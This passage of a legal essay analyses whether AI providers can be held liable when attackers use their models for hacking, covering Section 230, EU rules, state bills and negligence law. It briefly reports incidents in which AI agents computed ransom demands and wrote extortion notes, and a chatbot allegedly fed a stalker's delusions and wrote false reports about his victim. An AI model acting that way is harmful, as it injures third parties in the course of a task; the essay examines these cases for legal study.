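Congress passed Section 230 partly in response to early cases that punished services for monitoring their users. Courts soon read it broadly. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user posted advertisements for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing, and gave Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran received death threats and complained repeatedly to AOL, then sued, arguing that it had acted too slowly. A federal appeals court ruled for AOL, reasoning that if complaints could trigger liability, services would delete whatever anyone complained about. A service can therefore keep its protection even if it knows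 about unlawful content and leaves it up.

Section 512 requires more of the host, which must take down material when a copyright owner sends a notice identifying it. If the user objects, the host normally restores the material unless the owner sues. Anyone who knowingly lies in a notice is liable for the damage. The host doesn't have to search for piracy, but it loses protection if it ignores facts that make infringement apparent. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), a federal appeals court held that those facts must point to particular infringing items, so a general awareness that users upload pirated clips is not enough.

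Section 512 is probably less valuable to online services now that *Cox* has greatly reduced their copyright liability. Similarly, few AI providers will do expensive work to qualify for protection if they face little liability without it.

The DSA is closer to what an AI safe harbor might need, since it covers stolen data and fraud as well as piracy. Under Article 6, a host is protected from liability until it has actual knowledge of illegal content or activity. When a victim seeks damages, the host also loses protection if it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. In either case, it can still avoid liability by promptly removing or blocking the content. Article 8 bars governments from making providers monitor everything their users store or send. Under Article 7, a provider that searches for illegal content voluntarily, carefully and in good faith does not lose its protection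 just for searching. Courts can still order a protected host to stop an infringement.

These rules would need changes to work for hacking. A record company can find its own song online and tell the host where it is, but a hospital usually learns of an intrusion after the damage has begun, and may never learn which model the attacker used. The warning would have to come from the provider's own monitoring, the police or a security company. A rule that protects providers until they know of misuse, without requiring them to look for it, might therefore favor the providers that monitor least.

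### Section 230 and what a model writes

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". The statute defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part," for creating or developing the information. This definition is bad for AI companies because the model writes the malicious program that the attacker requests, and two parties can both be responsible for the same content. Reason sets out the view that a chatbot such as ChatGPT is itself the content provider.

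Courts have narrowed the phrase "in part" with the material-contribution test, under which a service loses protection only if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The website made people who were looking for housemates state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and it used the answers to match them. The court held that the site had helped to develop the allegedly discriminatory content, so Section 230 did not protect that part of its service. Section 230 still protected the site for an open comment box in which users wrote whatever they liked.

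This test gives AI providers a better argument. Running code that tries passwords on a hospital's login page is lawful if the hospital has agreed to it and unlawful if it has not. If the customer lied about having the hospital's agreement, the provider could argue that its model was a neutral tool and that the customer was responsible for the illegality. This argument looks strong when an attacker asks the model to fix the grammar in a ransom note he wrote, but weak when the model calculates the ransom from the victim's finances and writes the note itself, as Claude Code did in the August 2025 case.

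The closest recent rulings concern advertising and personal data. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) describes two March 2026 decisions involving Meta. In *Bouck*, the court rejected Meta's Section 230 defense because its generative AI had allegedly contributed to the wording of advertisements. In *Suddeth*, the court accepted the defense because the plaintiffs complained about how Meta's algorithms amplified content. The court in *Bouck* still dismissed the case in June, ruling that federal securities law displaced the plaintiffs' claims.

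An earlier decision, *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), supports the same conclusion as *Suddeth*. The court held that a website does not lose Section 230 protection by using generative AI to moderate content, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*. Courts seem to be distinguishing AI that sorts what other people wrote from AI that writes something new.

A case against the data broker LiveRamp makes it harder for AI companies to argue that a model only recombines what people have already written. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the court held LiveRamp to be a content provider because it was partly responsible for creating the dossiers it sold about people. Justice Neil Gorsuch had expressed a similar view of AI during a 2023 Supreme Court argument, remarking that AI can generate poetry and polemics, which goes "beyond picking, choosing,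 analyzing, or digesting content", as quoted in GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*. The statute uses similar verbs to describe the software it covers. However, remarks at oral argument don't bind any court.

The hospital could also argue that Section 230 doesn't apply to its claim, because the law blocks only claims that treat the service as a publisher or speaker. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, notes that claims about design, safety features or a duty of care have sometimes gone ahead. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), for example, parents blamed a fatal car crash on a Snapchat feature that displayed users' speed. The hospital could say that it objects to the provider's decision to keep running an intruder's commands, not to anything the provider published. That argument fits coding agents particularly well, since they act on a network as well as producing text.

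AI companies are already defending their models' output in court. In July 2026 a court refused to end the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google over false AI-generated statements, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A provider confident of immunity would have less need for ordinary negligence arguments like these.

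Section 230 has also become less useful for ending lawsuits early. In *California v. Meta* (August 2026), the Ninth Circuit held that a company can't immediately appeal when a trial judge denies it Section 230 protection. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, warns that large and small services will have to fight long and costly cases before they can win. Avoiding those costs may matter as much to a small provider as winning.

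Congress could settle whether AI companies have immunity for content their systems generate. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to make clear that they do not, but Senator Ted Cruz objected and the Senate did not pass it (Fortune, 2025). Unless Congress acts, a provider would be unwise to count on Section 230 in a hacking case.

### Whether a chatbot is a "hosting" service in EU law

The DSA defines hosting as storing information "provided by, and at the request of," a user. A chatbot service does some of this. If an attacker uploads stolen patient records for the model to sort, the provider is storing information the attacker provided, and Article 6 may protect the provider until it knows what the files are. The same could be true of saved prompts and chat histories.

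The model's answers differ because the user asks for them but does not provide them. According to the DSA's preamble, the protection does not cover information that comes from the service itself. A provider could reply that its computers process each request automatically, and EU courts have long protected services whose role is neutral, technical and automatic. But that test came from cases about services that stored or displayed what customers had supplied, and a model that writes a new program does more than that.

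The EU's AI Act complicates the question slightly. According to its preamble, an AI system may be an intermediary service, or part of one, under the DSA. The example given is a chatbot that searches the web and combines the results into one answer. Intermediaries have duties under the DSA, but they are not guaranteed protection for everything their services produce.

The Regional Court of Munich temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims about two publishers in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. The overviews had confused the publishers with other companies and wrongly linked them to scams and subscription traps. According to Techdirt's *liability* archive, the court held that the overviews were Google's own content because they made connections that appeared in none of the linked sources. The ruling was preliminary, came from a regional court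 and concerned damage to reputation, but a court that followed its reasoning would probably treat a model's malicious code as the provider's own content too. The hospital would still need a claim under national law, because losing the DSA's protection does not in itself make a provider liable.

### Illinois SB 3444

If the older safe harbors don't fit, legislators can write one for AI. Illinois bill SB 3444, from February 2026, was a notably generous attempt. The bill, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or more than $100 million in computing costs.

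The bill protects these developers only against claims for "critical harms". A critical harm is death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a model caused or materially enabled. The harm must also have come about through either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct with "no meaningful human intervention" that would be a crime if a person did it.

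To qualify, the developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, which generally means by consciously taking an unjustified risk. It must have published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model, and published a summary of its risk assessments at release. It could skip both if it did not reasonably foresee that the new model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated in a similar way. A developer with a suitable protocol could also qualify by accepting the EU's code for general-purpose AI or by agreeing to let an American federal agency evaluate its models. A developer that met these terms would not be liable for a catastrophe even if it had been careless.

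Most cyber extortion would not reach the thresholds. Ransom demands in Anthropic's August 2025 case ran to hundreds of thousands of dollars per victim. Even if all 17 victims had paid $1 million each, the total would have been $17 million, less than 2% of the $1 billion required. Victims also pay for clean-up and lose business, but total losses would have had to average almost $59 million per victim to reach that amount. A few attacks do cost more than $1 billion, such as the 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which disrupted medical payments across the United States and cost the company's owner about $3 billion. Even then, lost revenue and emergency spending probably would not all count as property damage.

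The requirement of no meaningful human intervention would exclude more cases. Even the attacks by ShinyHunters affiliates, who left most of the work to agents, might not meet it, because a court could easily find that choosing to rob a company is meaningful intervention. A provider might try to add up the losses from many attacks, because the bill does not require a single incident to cause the whole loss, but each attack would still have to meet the test for human involvement.

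An attack below the threshold would fall under ordinary law, so the hospital could sue as if SB 3444 did not exist. Oddly, a careless provider might have to pay for one hospital's clean-up but not for a disaster that its model caused on its own. Supporters can answer that a company can insure against small claims, whereas one enormous judgment might destroy it. But the bill offered the disaster's victims no other source of compensation.

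OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026. A spokesperson said that the approach reduced serious risks while still getting the technology to people and businesses (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anthropic opposed it, calling it "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That overstated the bill's scope, since the bill did not affect claims for smaller harms. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, told Fortune that developers would get near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for meeting a very weak requirement. Lior thought that intent would be very hard to prove. A victim could instead have tried to prove recklessness, which is usually easier, but would still have needed evidence of what people inside the company knew.

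The bill was unpopular outside the industry too. According to the advocacy group Secure AI, 90% of the Illinois residents it polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability (Miller, 2026, *It's just a bill*). Secure AI asked about exemption in general, so the poll reveals little about what people think of a safe harbor with serious conditions.

OpenAI changed its position in May. Its representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, told the Illinois Senate in writing that the company did not support SB 3444's safe harbor and had backed the bill for other reasons, including greater consistency with emerging national standards. According to a later column by Miller, she said some people had mistaken the company's silence on the provision for an endorsement. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed a rival bill without the safe harbor, SB 315, which became law in July. SB 3444 appears to be stalled. Illinois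 General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records that the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, the day the bill's last deadline expired.

### Publishing a plan and following it

SB 3444 dealt badly with the risk that a company would publish an excellent plan and then ignore it. The developer had to follow its protocol "prior to the release" of the model, but downstream misuse happens after release. The protocol had to describe how the developer would monitor for critical harm if it deployed the model itself, but a provider could promise to review every serious alert within a day, release the model and then dismiss the review team. It would still have met the publication conditions, and a victim would have to prove that dismissing the team was reckless. The bill also set no minimum standard for the protocol's contents, so a company could comply easily by promising little.

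Careful drafting can do much to keep a safe harbor from protecting companies whose safeguards are weak or not followed. Ohio has had a safe harbor since 2018 for businesses that suffer data breaches. A business has a defense to certain negligence claims if it creates, maintains and complies with a written security program that reasonably conforms to a recognized industry framework. The framework limits how weak the program can be. Because this is an affirmative defense, the business must prove that it complied with the program.

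Courts can enforce such a condition. In 2018 a federal appeals court denied Cox the protection of section 512 in a lawsuit by the music company BMG. Cox had a written policy on repeat infringers, but evidence showed that employees had routinely reconnected customers soon after cutting them off. BMG needed an expensive lawsuit to get that evidence, which came from Cox's internal emails. An outside auditor could catch the same problem earlier if it has access to the provider's alerts and account decisions as well as its documents.

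A provider might also follow its plan in general but not in the case that matters, for example by reviewing 99% of serious alerts on time but missing the one about the hospital's attacker. A safe harbor that requires only overall compliance would still protect that provider, while one that requires perfect compliance would protect hardly anyone. Legislators could require a sound overall system and also withdraw protection for any harm that results from the provider's failure to review a serious alert. Section 512 similarly combines general and specific duties.

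### Certification and federal bills

California considered having outside experts decide which companies qualified for protection. Under the 2025 draft of SB 813, the attorney general would have designated private organizations to certify AI models and applications. A company whose model or application was certified at the time of an injury would have had an affirmative defense to claims for personal injury or property damage, except claims of intentional misconduct.

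The California Senate Judiciary Committee identified several weaknesses in the bill. Its sponsor, a nonprofit called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier. Certifiers would have audited their own independence, and the attorney general could not have changed their plans for assessing companies. The California Chamber of Commerce and the state's association of plaintiffs' lawyers opposed the bill.

Fathom's co-founder, Andrew Freedman, said that a revised bill would change the type of legal protection on offer (Axios' *Bill spotlight*, 2025). By July 2026 the protection seems to have been removed. The summary in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists auditing standards and criteria for expert auditors, but no immunity. The bill became law on 9 September 2026 (CalMatters' *SB 813*, 2026) and takes effect in January. Sen. Jerry McNerney,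 who wrote it, describes a voluntary system of independent assessments and mentions no liability protection (his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

Other states have moved cautiously, and independent checks have so far won support more easily than the immunity meant to reward them. Virginia ordered a study of independent verification in April 2026, according to Fathom (2026), and Connecticut's legislature passed a bill with a voluntary pilot program. An Ohio bill to license verification organizations went to a committee in February 2026, according to BillTrack50, and the Minnesota Legislature has a similar proposal.

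The industry may do better in Washington. In *How Big Tech is trying to shut down California's AI rules*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, the policy analyst Dean Ball predicts that the leading developers could most easily unite behind a federal standard that shields them from most liability. Sen. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, proposed in June 2025, is narrower. It would protect developers when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their models to serve clients, provided the developers publish specified information about those models. The bill is still a proposal, and it addresses a very different situation from that of a criminal posing as a security tester.

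Two broader federal drafts would displace some state law. One is the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released as a discussion draft in June 2026. It would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The California Assembly committee notes that large developers would have to hire licensed verification organizations twice a year to check their compliance. The draft would also extend a 2015 law that serves as a conditional safe harbor, protecting companies from liability when they monitor their own networks or share information about cyber threats under its rules.

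Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft in September 2026. It would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Neither draft has become law.

Whether the hospital could sue might depend on how Congress worded the override. Its claim would probably be for negligence, which is judge-made law and not a statute about AI. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a federal statute displacing any state "law or regulation" on boat safety did not block ordinary injury claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that a statute displacing state "requirements" for medical devices did block such claims. If Congress displaced negligence claims and put nothing in their place, providers would have a safe harbor without having to meet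 any conditions.

### How the hospital would fare

In Case 1, where the provider had no warning, existing safe harbors would offer it little protection. Section 230 and the DSA probably don't cover malicious code written by the provider's own model, and SB 3444 would not have covered a loss this small. A safe harbor designed for cyber misuse could protect the provider if it had taken the required steps, which might include extra checks on customers who ask for hacking help. The hospital would then bear the loss unless it could find the attacker. If the provider had skipped a step, it would lose this protection, but the hospital would still have to prove its claim under ordinary law.

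The design matters most in Case 2, where the provider left a flagged account open. Under the 2025 version of SB 813, a certified provider could have kept its defense to a claim for property damage unless the hospital proved intentional misconduct. Under a rule modeled on section 512 or the DSA, the provider would lose protection if it knew about the crime and failed to act. An unopened alert is harder to judge because honest security testers might set off the same alert, so it may not make a crime apparent. Legislators could avoid this question by requiring providers to review serious alerts within a fixed time. A provider that missed the deadline would lose its protection, whether or not anyone had opened the alert.

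In Case 3, there is no account to close, so conditions based on knowledge of misuse would do little. The provider's protection would have to depend on what it did before publishing the weights. SB 3444's focus on testing before release suits open-weight models better than hosted ones, although the harm in this case is far too small for the bill to apply. Certification would raise another problem, because the certifier would have examined the original model, not the version with its safeguards removed. A website that hosts the altered version has a stronger claim to existing protection than the model's developer, because it stores a file that someone else uploaded, and Section 230 and the DSA protect that kind of service.

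## The view that providers should pay when they fail to take reasonable care

Without a safe harbor, a provider's liability would depend mainly on negligence law. The provider would have to pay only if a reasonably careful company in its position would have done more. It would owe nothing for a reasonable mistake, but it could not escape liability for carelessness by proving that it meant no harm.

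Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale, describes negligence as the only kind of tort liability that clearly covers AI developers today, because courts have not settled whether software is a product. Most scholars of AI liability want a stricter rule, but he defends negligence, partly because general-purpose models can cause harm in so many ways. Product liability may not cover a company that gives its model away, lets thieves steal the weights, or entrusts a dangerous model that has no defect to the wrong customer. A general duty to be careful can cover all these cases.

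Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence law can take account of a model's benefits to people who never pay for it. He doubts, for example, that a developer should pay just because its model taught programming so well that a beginner learned enough to empty someone's crypto wallet. If a company is liable only for unjustified decisions, its interest in where to draw the line roughly matches the public's. The line can also move, because once powerful hacking models are widely available, he thinks, publishing another one may help defenders more than attackers. But he rejects as indefensible the idea that the developer of a base model should never be liable for misuse.

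Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue for holding the companies behind AI programs to an objective standard of reasonable care, whatever anyone intended. Many laws depend on intent, which AI programs lack, so a company might escape those laws by replacing people with software. Under their proposal, a company that hosts a program for others would have to make it reasonably safe, and designers would be responsible for foreseeable misuse. Their worked examples are defamation and copyright. Missing intent is less of a problem in hacking cases, because a user such as an extortionist has intent, but their account of a host's duty fits hosted models well.

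Bryan Choi and Chinmayi Sharma, whom Ramakrishnan also cites, propose a professional standard of care modeled on medical malpractice. In most malpractice cases, a doctor who did what competent doctors customarily do has not been negligent. A similar standard would give engineers a clearer target than "reasonable care". However, medicine has licensing boards and a long record of accepted practice, while a handful of companies dominate frontier AI and could keep the standard low by all taking few precautions.

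### Whether the provider owes the hospital any care

The judge first decides whether the provider owed a duty of care to the hospital, with which it had no relationship. People whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm generally owe a duty of care to those they might hurt. California has this rule in a statute, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee summarizes as making everyone responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care or skill.

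Courts are more reluctant to impose liability when the complaint is that the defendant failed to stop somebody else. A bystander who watches a burglary need not intervene. Courts make exceptions for special relationships, most famously in *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), where a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a woman and later did. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

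Much therefore depends on whether a judge thinks the provider merely failed to stop an intruder or helped create the risk by running the intruder's tools. The second view fits hosted models better, and under it the general duty to take reasonable care should apply.

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law that judges often follow, partly supports the hospital. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably enables someone else's misconduct. A comment on the section, which Ramakrishnan quotes, warns against applying this too freely to ordinary commerce. A good billboard will distract some drivers, and a few car buyers will drive recklessly, but judges should consider public policy before letting juries decide whether the advertiser or dealer was careless. Courts have held, for example, that car dealers need not check whether customers have a driver's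 license.

New York's highest court took a similar view of guns in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001). It held that manufacturers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns, because they were several steps removed from the criminals and could not control them. But the court accepted that a duty can arise when a defendant's relationship with the wrongdoer puts it in the best position to prevent the harm. The provider of an open-weight model is in much the same position as the gun manufacturers, but the provider of a hosted model has more control because it can monitor how people use the model and cut off their access.

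Negligent entrustment is the closest established claim for Case 2, in which the provider had flagged the account. Someone who supplies a thing to another person can be liable for the resulting harm if they know, or have reason to know, that the person is likely to misuse it dangerously. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), a store sold a rifle to a visibly drunk man, who shot his former girlfriend. The Florida Supreme Court allowed her claim against the store. Traditional entrustment cases concern physical objects, so a provider would argue that access to a model doesn't count. An older *Restatement* rule avoids that difficulty because it also covers defendants who let someone use a thing, or carry on an activity, under their control.

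Ramakrishnan similarly thinks that a programming teacher whose student turns to online fraud should rarely face a lawsuit, but perhaps should if she had very strong and specific reason to expect the fraud. He wants judges to dismiss many weak misuse claims early, before the cost of defending them makes providers withdraw useful features. Judges can already do this, for example by ruling that a defendant owed no duty of care. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that employers had no duty to stop COVID-19 from spreading to their workers' households, partly because of how such liability would affect the community. Ramakrishnan would not protect every provider this way. He thinks a developer in a suicide case might properly be liable if it had failed to install readily available monitoring that would have caught strong warning signs.

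### A cost-benefit test for the flagged account

If there is a duty, the hospital must show that the provider breached it. The best-known test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor with nobody aboard. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is careless if the burden of a precaution (*B*) is less than the probability of harm without it (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*):

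*B < P × L*

For example, suppose that in Case 2 a full review of the flagged account, including a call to the hospital, costs $50,000. Without the review, there is a 2% chance that the customer causes a $10 million loss. The expected loss is 0.02 × $10,000,000, or $200,000, which is four times the cost of the review, so a provider that leaves the account open without one is negligent.

The provider's lawyers would point out that the $200,000 assumes a perfect review, and that a precaution's value depends on how much it reduces the risk. If reviewers catch only half of the real attackers, the review is worth $100,000. If half of those they catch would have carried out the same attack with an open-weight model anyway, it is worth $50,000, and the provider only breaks even. The lawyers would also count the harm to honest customers. At a 2% risk, about 49 out of 50 flagged customers would never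 cause such a loss, and some of them would have their work interrupted.

The hospital's lawyers would challenge the $50,000 figure. A first look by one employee might cost $100, which is worth spending if it lowers the chance of a $10 million loss by one in 100,000. Most accounts would need no further review. A jury could find a provider careless for skipping cheap checks that would help it decide where it needs expensive ones.

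By the same calculation, a provider has to do much less when it has no warning. If one unflagged account in a million would cause a $10 million loss, the expected loss is $10 per account. That might justify an automated identity check, but not phoning every security tester's supposed clients.

Juries rarely make these calculations, and nobody knows the true probabilities. The test is still useful because each side has to say which precaution was missing, what it would have cost, and how much it would have helped.

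### What reasonable care could mean in 2026

A jury would want to know what other providers do. Ramakrishnan describes several precautions that companies with hosted models already take, including automated and human monitoring for suspicious use and identity checks for sensitive features. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced a program that lets users do high-risk security work after verifying their identity. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June with safeguards that pass some queries to a less capable model. A competitor that sold an equally capable model would struggle to justify having no comparable protection.

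A provider can be negligent even if it follows industry practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Hand found the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could go further by penalizing a developer after a catastrophe if it had skipped a precaution that a comparable company used and that would plausibly have prevented the harm.

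A jury can also judge a provider's care against its published safety framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish these frameworks, and the legislature found that public safety depends partly on developers "taking due care". The frameworks mainly concern catastrophes, so one may not promise anything about an attack on a single hospital. It could still help the hospital prove that the company foresaw cyber misuse and considered certain precautions affordable.

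A provider's internal rules could be more damaging. Suppose its manual requires staff to review serious alerts within a day, but nobody looked at the hospital's attacker for three weeks. Courts often let juries hear such evidence, but a company's rules do not automatically set the legal standard. In *Wal-Mart v. Wright* (2002), the Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial of a customer's claim over a fall because the jury instructions had treated the store's manuals as a guide to ordinary care. Punishing companies for choosing to be more careful than the law requires would give them a reason to write weaker rules. Ramakrishnan himself fears that liability discourages developers from investigating risks.

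When a model clearly malfunctions, for example by doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, he would let the plaintiff reach a jury without other evidence of carelessness. Courts already allow this for some accidents, such as a barrel falling from a warehouse window onto a pedestrian. The proposal fits some kinds of misuse better than others. A model that tests passwords for a supposed security tester is behaving sensibly given what the customer told it, but one that calculates a ransom based on a victim's accounts looks much more like it has malfunctioned.

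### When the attacker's crime breaks the chain

The hospital must also show that the provider's carelessness caused the loss. This is often hard to prove because the attacker might have succeeded with another model. Even if he needed this one, a court could treat his crime, rather than the provider's carelessness, as the legal cause of the loss, unless the risk of such a crime was the reason the provider had to take care. For example, a hotel that gives a stranger a guest's room key can't use the stranger's crime as a defense if he steals from the room. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to hacking in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), after criminals stole the personal data of about 62,000 employees of a hospital group. The employees said that UPMC had stored the data without adequate protection, and the court held that the hackers' crimes did not relieve UPMC of its duty of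 care. A provider that ignores signs of hacking would likewise struggle to argue that the hacking was unforeseeable. It would have a better argument if the customer did something quite different from what the signs suggested, such as using a stolen address to find and assault a nurse.

*Dittman* is also a warning to hospitals, because the careless party was a hospital group. A provider could try to reduce what it owes by showing that the plaintiff used weak passwords or ignored a known flaw.

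The last element is damage. Negligence law most readily compensates bodily injury and property damage, which would include harm to a patient whose condition worsened because the hospital postponed surgery. The hospital would find it harder to recover its own lost income and clean-up costs, since many states restrict claims for purely financial loss. But the patient would have to prove a longer chain of causation than the hospital would, running from the provider to the attacker to the hospital's decision to postpone.

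### Lawsuits by people whom a chatbot user harmed

People harmed by chatbot users have begun to sue providers, and their cases raise the same question of what a provider owes a stranger. *Doe v. OpenAI*, filed in a California court in April 2026, closely resembles Case 2. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), an anonymous woman alleges that ChatGPT fed her former boyfriend's delusions and wrote false clinical reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and clients.

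Doe says that OpenAI's automated system flagged the man for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity in August 2025 and deactivated his account. The next day a human reviewer restored it, although his conversations included one titled "Violence list expansion" and named people he was targeting. Doe reported him to OpenAI on 13 November, according to excerpts from her complaint published by The Volokh Conspiracy. She says the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but took no further action. Police arrested the man in January on charges that included communicating bomb threats.

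Doe is suing for negligence, defective design, failure to warn and unfair competition, and wants punitive damages and changes to ChatGPT. On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The temporary order did not decide whether OpenAI owed her a duty. OpenAI said it suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation, which is hard to reconcile with what Doe says happened in November. If her allegations are true, she has an unusually strong claim that OpenAI had been warned, because someone there read the warning and she sent another.

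Two more suits come from the estates of Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother, Suzanne Adams. Soelberg killed Adams and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT encouraged his delusions. The estates' claims include strict liability, negligent design, negligent failure to warn and wrongful death, according to Courthouse News. OpenAI asked a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to halt or dismiss the federal case because of the parallel one in state court. He refused in April 2026 because the state case might not resolve everything, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He did not decide whether anyone was negligent.

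Law360 reports that OpenAI denies any duty to warn in the Florida State University case. The widow of a man killed in the shooting argues that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). A hacking victim might also face a free speech defense, although code that breaks into a network for a customer looks less like speech than a conversation does. A newer suit alleges that ChatGPT gave a North Carolina woman a "personalized plan" to murder her husband (Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*).

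None of these plaintiffs has yet won a reported ruling that a provider owes a duty of care to a user's victim. Such a ruling would help the hospital, but a provider can recognize a threat of violence against a named person more easily than a hacking attempt, because an intruder's request to scan a network is usually identical to an honest tester's.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since January 2026, California has barred AI providers from arguing in their defense that their system caused the harm autonomously. The rule, enacted by AB 316 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, applies to any defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025)).

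The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as narrow but targeted. It is narrow because AB 316 does not make anyone liable. The plaintiff must still prove every element of negligence, and the defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame others. In September 2025, the California Legislature amended the bill to clarify which defenses remain.

In a misuse case, the provider's main argument is that a human criminal caused the harm, and AB 316 still allows that argument. The law matters more when the criminal gave only vague instructions, as some of the ShinyHunters affiliates did. A provider sued in California over such an attack could not defend itself by arguing that the agent, not the company, decided which passwords to steal.

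### Fault in European law

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove across the EU. The directive would have helped claimants with evidence but left the definition of fault largely to national law.

First, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system suspected of causing damage, if the claimant showed that the claim was plausible. If a company disobeyed, the court would have presumed that the company had breached its duty of care unless it proved otherwise.

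Second, courts could have presumed that the company's fault caused the AI's output, or its failure to produce one. The claimant would have had to show that the company breached a duty meant to prevent that kind of damage, that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and that the output led to the damage. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court thought causation excessively difficult to prove.

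The hospital would have gained less than this suggests, because "high-risk" referred to the AI Act's list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, which would not normally include a general-purpose coding agent. The preamble also excluded cases in which an AI only gave information or advice and a human then decided what to do. That would have excluded an attack in which the attacker followed the AI's instructions himself, but probably not one in which his agent broke in for him.

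Governments and industry were divided over whether the directive was needed. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year. Claimants still have to rely on the fault rules of the 27 member states, and EU law normally applies those of the country where the damage occurs.

Differences between national laws can decide a case. French law requires anyone whose fault causes damage to compensate for it, with no fixed list of protected interests. Germany's main provision protects life, health, freedom, property and similar rights, so a German hospital would usually need another legal basis to recover lost income alone. But German courts expect people who create a source of danger to take reasonable precautions for others, which resembles the American duty of care. In both countries, the hospital would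 normally have to prove fault without relying on the directive.

### Whether the standard is too vague and slow

Critics say that "reasonable care" gives engineers almost no guidance. Providers release new models every few months, while a lawsuit can take years, so a court might decide in 2029 what a company should have done about a model it retired in 2026. Juries in different states could also disagree about the same safeguard. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that it is harder for plaintiffs to win under negligence than under strict liability, particularly while norms of reasonable AI safety are still emerging.

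Settlements further delay court rulings on what counts as reasonable care. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to proceed with her suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. As Ramakrishnan notes, the company and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and four related ones. This spared the families years of litigation but kept the courts from using these cases to define reasonable care.

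The objection is strongest for novel precautions. For example, nobody could confidently tell a provider today how many refused requests should trigger a ban. The objection is much weaker when a company received a serious alert and did nothing, because a jury can judge that without a settled body of AI law. Companies also respond to the threat of liability before courts have worked out the details. Calo thinks negligence law can push AI companies toward better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

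Legislators can make the standard more precise without replacing it. If a statute set a deadline for reviewing serious alerts, many courts would treat missing it without a valid excuse as negligence in itself. Ramakrishnan no longer thinks lawsuits are enough. In 2024 he called tort law the best way to regulate AI and thought detailed regulation might be premature. Now that highly dangerous capabilities are emerging, he wants independent experts or officials to check developers' precautions before anyone is hurt.

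### The three test cases

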